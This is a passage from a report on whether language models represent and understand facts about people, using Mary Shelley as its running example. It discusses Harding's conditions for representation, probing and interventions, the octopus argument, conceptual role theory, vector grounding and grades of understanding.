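So far, this report has treated information in an activation as a representation if the model also uses it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes that an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Philosophers spell out these three conditions in different ways, so Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory and proposes a test for each.

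The test for information is a probe. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so it sets a minimum for the information. Suppose half the people in a dataset died before 1800. The uncertainty about which half someone belongs to is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If a probe has an average loss of 0.30 on new people, the activations carry at least 0.39 of that 0.69.

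To test whether a model uses encoded information, researchers remove the information and check whether the output gets worse. Harding adds that the intervention should leave other properties roughly unchanged and that the output should get worse in the expected way. For example, after losing information about when Mary Shelley died, a model completing "Mary Shelley died in 18" should spread its probability over more digits. If it started writing about her husband instead, the intervention probably damaged something else.

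The test for error starts with a wrong answer from the model. Harding imagines that BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because one of its activations misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, changing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. The test distinguishes a mistaken representation from a missing one, since a model with no information about the property has no representation of it to correct.

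Philosophers disagree about whether error belongs on the list. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) attributes to the philosopher Fred Dretske a strict notion of information, on which a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. A theory that equated representation with this kind of information would not allow for misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* leaves error out for a different reason, which is that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. On Harding's account, the same activation might represent Mary Shelley's dates when the model has to state them but not when it has to name her mother, so claims about what a model represents become less general.

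### Death, motherhood and authorship

Activations at people's names carry information about year of death, though static vectors for the right people carry about as much. The best evidence that models use this information comes from Heinzerling and Inui's edits, but these shifted both the birth and death years in the models' answers. This is a problem because, under Harding's framework, it may be indeterminate which of two closely correlated properties an activation represents.

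One remedy she discusses is to test cases in which the properties predict different results. William Godwin was born 36 years before Percy Shelley and died 14 years after him, so a direction for year of birth should place Godwin earlier and a direction for year of death should place him later. The errors of existing probes are far too large for one pair to show which property a direction encodes, but researchers could use many such pairs.

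The condition about error remains untested here. When a probe's estimate is off by 80 years, the error may come from the probe rather than the model. Heinzerling and Inui moved activations to push correct answers towards wrong ones. Harding's test would instead involve finding people whose dates a model gets wrong and checking whether moving the activation towards the true date corrects the answer.

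For the relation between a person and their mother, edits based on linear maps changed GPT-J's answers more often than the maps predicted them, so the maps probably miss some information that the model uses. Harding's account allows for this, because she treats probes as stand-ins for whatever the later layers do with an activation and considers the preference for linear probes open to revision.

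The evidence is thinnest for authorship. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy shows why it matters whether a representation is mistaken or missing. If the model answered only because his name was familiar, no internal state misrepresented who wrote the paper, and the model may have had no state for that fact.

A belief about Mary Shelley would require still more. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity across subjects. Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's first two conditions. The reversal curse is evidence against coherence. A model that can name a daughter's mother but not the mother's daughter might represent the link in one direction without the connections that a belief about the two women would need.

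### The octopus argument

Some critics would deny that a model understands language even if it met all these conditions. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't observe the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.

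One day the octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help.

The reasoning behind the story goes as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what people intend to communicate with it, and those intentions concern something outside language.
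2. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it.
3. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, meaning the signals themselves.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn how expressions relate to intentions.
5. The octopus therefore can't learn to understand English, however well it predicts.
6. A language model trained only on text is in the same position.

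Bender and Koller write the meaning relation as a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains communicative intentions. Text supplies the expressions without the intentions. The small talk succeeds, in their view, because A assumes that anyone who writes English means something by it, and so does all the work of interpretation.

The claim that form contains too little information is the most doubtful step. Andreas argued that a model can predict text better by inferring the writer's beliefs and aims, and people often state their intentions in writing. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text includes advice from people who have met bears. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current chatbots can give sensible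 advice in such cases.

Bender and Koller could reply that sensible advice still isn't understanding, but that reply depends more on their definition of understanding than on the bear example. Their conclusion also applies only to systems trained purely on form, and developers now train many models on images and on people's ratings of their answers too.

### People whom nobody alive has met

One of Bender and Koller's examples of language about the shared world is the question "When was Malala Yousafzai born?" We can ask the same question about Mary Shelley, who died in 1851. They point out that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, but no living person could pick out Mary Shelley either, except by comparing her with a portrait. Everything people now know about her comes from her writings, other people's testimony, and a few portraits and belongings. No one can do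 anything to her or for her, so no emergency like the bear attack could show that a biographer understands her and a model doesn't.

The demand for perceptual contact is too strong if it means that understanding a statement about a person requires having met her, because then no living reader would understand any statement about Mary Shelley. Reference doesn't require a meeting either if names work through chains of use, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls the prevailing view. Contact with a portrait or manuscript would be a weaker requirement, but many people who have read a good biography of her wouldn't meet it.

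A critic can reply that human readers have experience of other people. Someone who reads that Mary Wollstonecraft died eleven days after giving birth to Mary Shelley has met neither woman, but knows from life what mothers, babies and illness are. The octopus lacked this general kind of experience, because it had never encountered any coconut or rope. The critic can therefore drop the demand for contact with Mary Shelley and still insist on experience of people in general, and historical examples don't rebut that demand.

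How much such experience matters probably depends on the question. Having known grief hardly helps anyone say when Mary Shelley died or who wrote *Frankenstein*, but it may help a good deal in explaining why a woman who never knew her mother wrote about a creature whose maker abandons him. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people also have concepts with no direct basis in perception, such as justice, prime numbers and quarks. Models might have concepts of this kind too, but "mother" and "grief" seem to depend more on experience than "quark" does. Training on images doesn't supply that experience, because seeing a picture of a mother and child is very different from having a mother.

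### Meaning from relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition of meaning that the octopus argument starts from. They think the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, an idea that philosophers call conceptual role theory. Postage stamps made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house would still be stamps because of how they relate to letters, payment and delivery. Similarly, physics students learn what force, mass and acceleration are partly by learning that $f = ma$.

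Text contains many such relations. On this view, a model that assigns high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that someone can deliver them has acquired part of the concept of a stamp. The concept of an author also has a role, in that an author can write several books, share the credit, and still be the author if the title page names somebody else. Piantadosi and Hill also claim that having the right relations lets one determine what a word refers to.

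*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes some evidence that distances between vectors resemble people's judgements of similarity. But conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inference as well. "Mother" is close to "daughter" in meaning, but someone who has the concept of a mother can also infer from "Mary Wollstonecraft was Mary Shelley's mother" that Mary Shelley was Wollstonecraft's child. Models make that inference easily when the statement is in the prompt, but much less reliably when they learned the fact in training. They therefore seem to have the inferential role of "mother" without always applying it to facts from training.

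Other critics doubt that relations between concepts are enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the theory fits logical words like "and" best, because these don't refer to anything in the world, but they deny that even a model's "and" has a meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that theories based on inference still need some contact with the world, such as someone pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat".

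Names of people cause a more specific problem, because two families can have the same shape. The family on the right is invented:

| Mary Shelley's family | Clara Rossi's family |
|---|---|
| (Mary Shelley, mother, Mary Wollstonecraft) | (Clara Rossi, mother, Lucia Bianchi) |
| (Mary Shelley, father, William Godwin) | (Clara Rossi, father, Paolo Conti) |
| (Mary Shelley, spouse, Percy Shelley) | (Clara Rossi, spouse, Marco Rossi) |
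| (*Frankenstein*, author, Mary Shelley) | (*The Automaton*, author, Clara Rossi) |

Let $f$ be the function that takes each person or book on the left to the one opposite. For every relation $r$ in the table,

$$(x, r, y) \text{ holds exactly when } (f(x), r, f(y)) \text{ holds.}$$

Any description that uses only these relations therefore fits both Mary Shelley and Clara Rossi, or neither. If a model had only this pattern of relations, its state would be no more about Shelley than about Rossi. Hinton's English and Italian family trees had the same pattern as each other, and his network gave similar vectors to counterparts in the two families.

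Adding more facts would rule out Clara Rossi, who did not know Byron or live in London, and with enough details no other real person would fit. But "Byron" and "London" are also names in the pattern, so the objector can ask what connects them with a particular man and city. If every person, place and date has a counterpart, the same problem arises on a larger scale. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that people can know only the structure of the physical world.

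Something outside the pattern therefore has to determine what it refers to. According to Harding, a conceptual role theory can either add a separate account of reference or let the roles extend beyond the model into the world. She reports that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick chooses a separate account, based on causes. This can sensibly be combined with the chain account of names. The history of the name then determines that the model's state is about Mary Shelley, and the relations determine how much the model grasps about her. This means giving up the idea that the relations determine the reference by themselves.

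### Functions acquired in training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a model's vectors could be about anything in the world, which they call the vector grounding problem. They named it after an older puzzle about symbols, in which someone who knows no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

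Their answer appeals to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how this applies to models. Training is also a kind of selection, since it preserves internal states that improve the output. If training preserved a state because it tracked Mary Shelley, then activity in that state when the text is about Percy is an error. The model's training history therefore provides a basis for Harding's condition about error.

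The difficulty is to say what training selected the state for. Suppose that 90% of the passages naming an author of *Frankenstein* wrongly named Percy. If a model gives him the probability $p$ and Mary the rest, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. Training would penalise a model for insisting on the truth. The function of the resulting state would seem to be tracking what people write about the novel's author, not who the author was. A defender can say that the state normally tracks the author by tracking the text, much as a historian does, but a historian can decide that most of the texts are wrong.

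According to Lederman and Mahowald, Coelho Mollo and Millière think models gain the ability to refer in a later stage of training, when people rate their answers, because the raters apply a standard aimed at truth. A well-informed rater would reward "Mary" even if most passages said "Percy". However, the raters also know about Mary Shelley only from texts and other records, and they probably judge few answers about any one author. It is hard to see how those ratings would give a new function to a state that formed earlier.

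Harding raises the related problem that it is unclear whether learning from a prompt is the right kind of process to give a state a function. The models Qin and colleagues studied tracked family members first mentioned in the prompt, so earlier training could not have selected a state for those particular people. Grindrod rejects the whole approach because he finds it implausible that models are a source of mental content.

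### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz's own proposal is to replace the yes-or-no question with several kinds of understanding. They start from an idea common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguish three kinds of connection that a model can make:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Their example | A counterpart for Mary Shelley |
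|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge | One state for her name and for "the author of *Frankenstein*" |
| State-of-the-world | Different things, through facts | The link from the bridge to San Francisco | Links to her mother and her novel |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A procedure for modular addition | The rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother |

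Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to descriptions in other languages and to pictures, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the feature affects the output. The closest evidence about people comes from the neurons for famous individuals, which worked well in one model but inconsistently in others.

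The example of principled understanding comes from a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 55 and 71 the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new questions correctly as well. Researchers found that it had learned to treat a number $a$ as an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/113$ and to combine angles with formulas such as

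$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Because a full turn leads back to the start, the remainder comes out without any division.

Biography has few rules like this. Mary Shelley's parents and birthplace don't imply that she wrote *Frankenstein*, so people have to memorise that fact too, and a model's reliance on memory isn't evidence that it understands less. Much of understanding a person is being able to explain things about them, such as why Shelley published the novel anonymously. These explanations connect particular events without reducing them to a rule, and it isn't clear which of the three kinds they belong to.

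The requirement for state-of-the-world understanding may also be too easy to meet. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified account, one large weight between two features can store the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, but a database can link two entries in the same way. They would answer that each feature brings together many descriptions of a thing, which a database entry doesn't do. Their case would then depend mostly on showing that the features represent entities. They also cite Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for space and time, but given Barenholtz's comparison with static vectors, the interventions on the bridge feature are better evidence.

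Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about how often models understand in practice, because several mechanisms usually contribute to an answer at once. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name separately makes basketball more likely. Some mechanisms do little more than recite. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment that removed the weights whose effects were limited to particular inputs. The models then did worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason and to answer questions about a text they were given. By this measure, stored facts about authors are more like recitation than reasoning.

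We can't tell from a correct answer about Mary Shelley which mechanism produced it. Even when researchers find a good mechanism, a cruder one can override it. Beckmann and Queloz mention models that contain a procedure for checking whether an argument is logically valid, yet accept valid arguments less often when the premises are implausible. They conclude that we should not trust a model's answers the way we trust a person who looks for a few principles behind many facts.

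### Disputes over facts and over a word

In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. This kind of split can reflect two different disagreements.

Whether an encoding counts as understanding is partly a factual question. Researchers can test whether "Mary Shelley" and "the author of *Frankenstein*" lead to the same internal state, whether correcting that state fixes a wrong answer, and whether the links between her and her mother work in both directions. Pavlick argues that the whole question is ultimately empirical, because researchers can study whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

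Even if a model passed all those tests, people who mean different things by "understanding" could still disagree about whether it understood. Beckmann and Queloz would have good reason to say that it understood a number of things about Mary Shelley, since it had made the right connections. Bender and Koller could accept every result and still disagree, because they define understanding as recovering what someone intended to communicate. If they also accepted that the model's answers were as good as a well-informed person's, further tests of the answers would not resolve the disagreement. The octopus argument does include a factual prediction, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Evidence can count against that prediction without counting against the definition.

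The reply about experience of persons can also be partly tested. If a model has never lost anyone, it may make mistakes about grief that bereaved readers of Mary Shelley's journals would not, and researchers could look for those mistakes. If they found none, whether understanding her grief includes having felt something like it would still depend on how people want to use the word "understanding".
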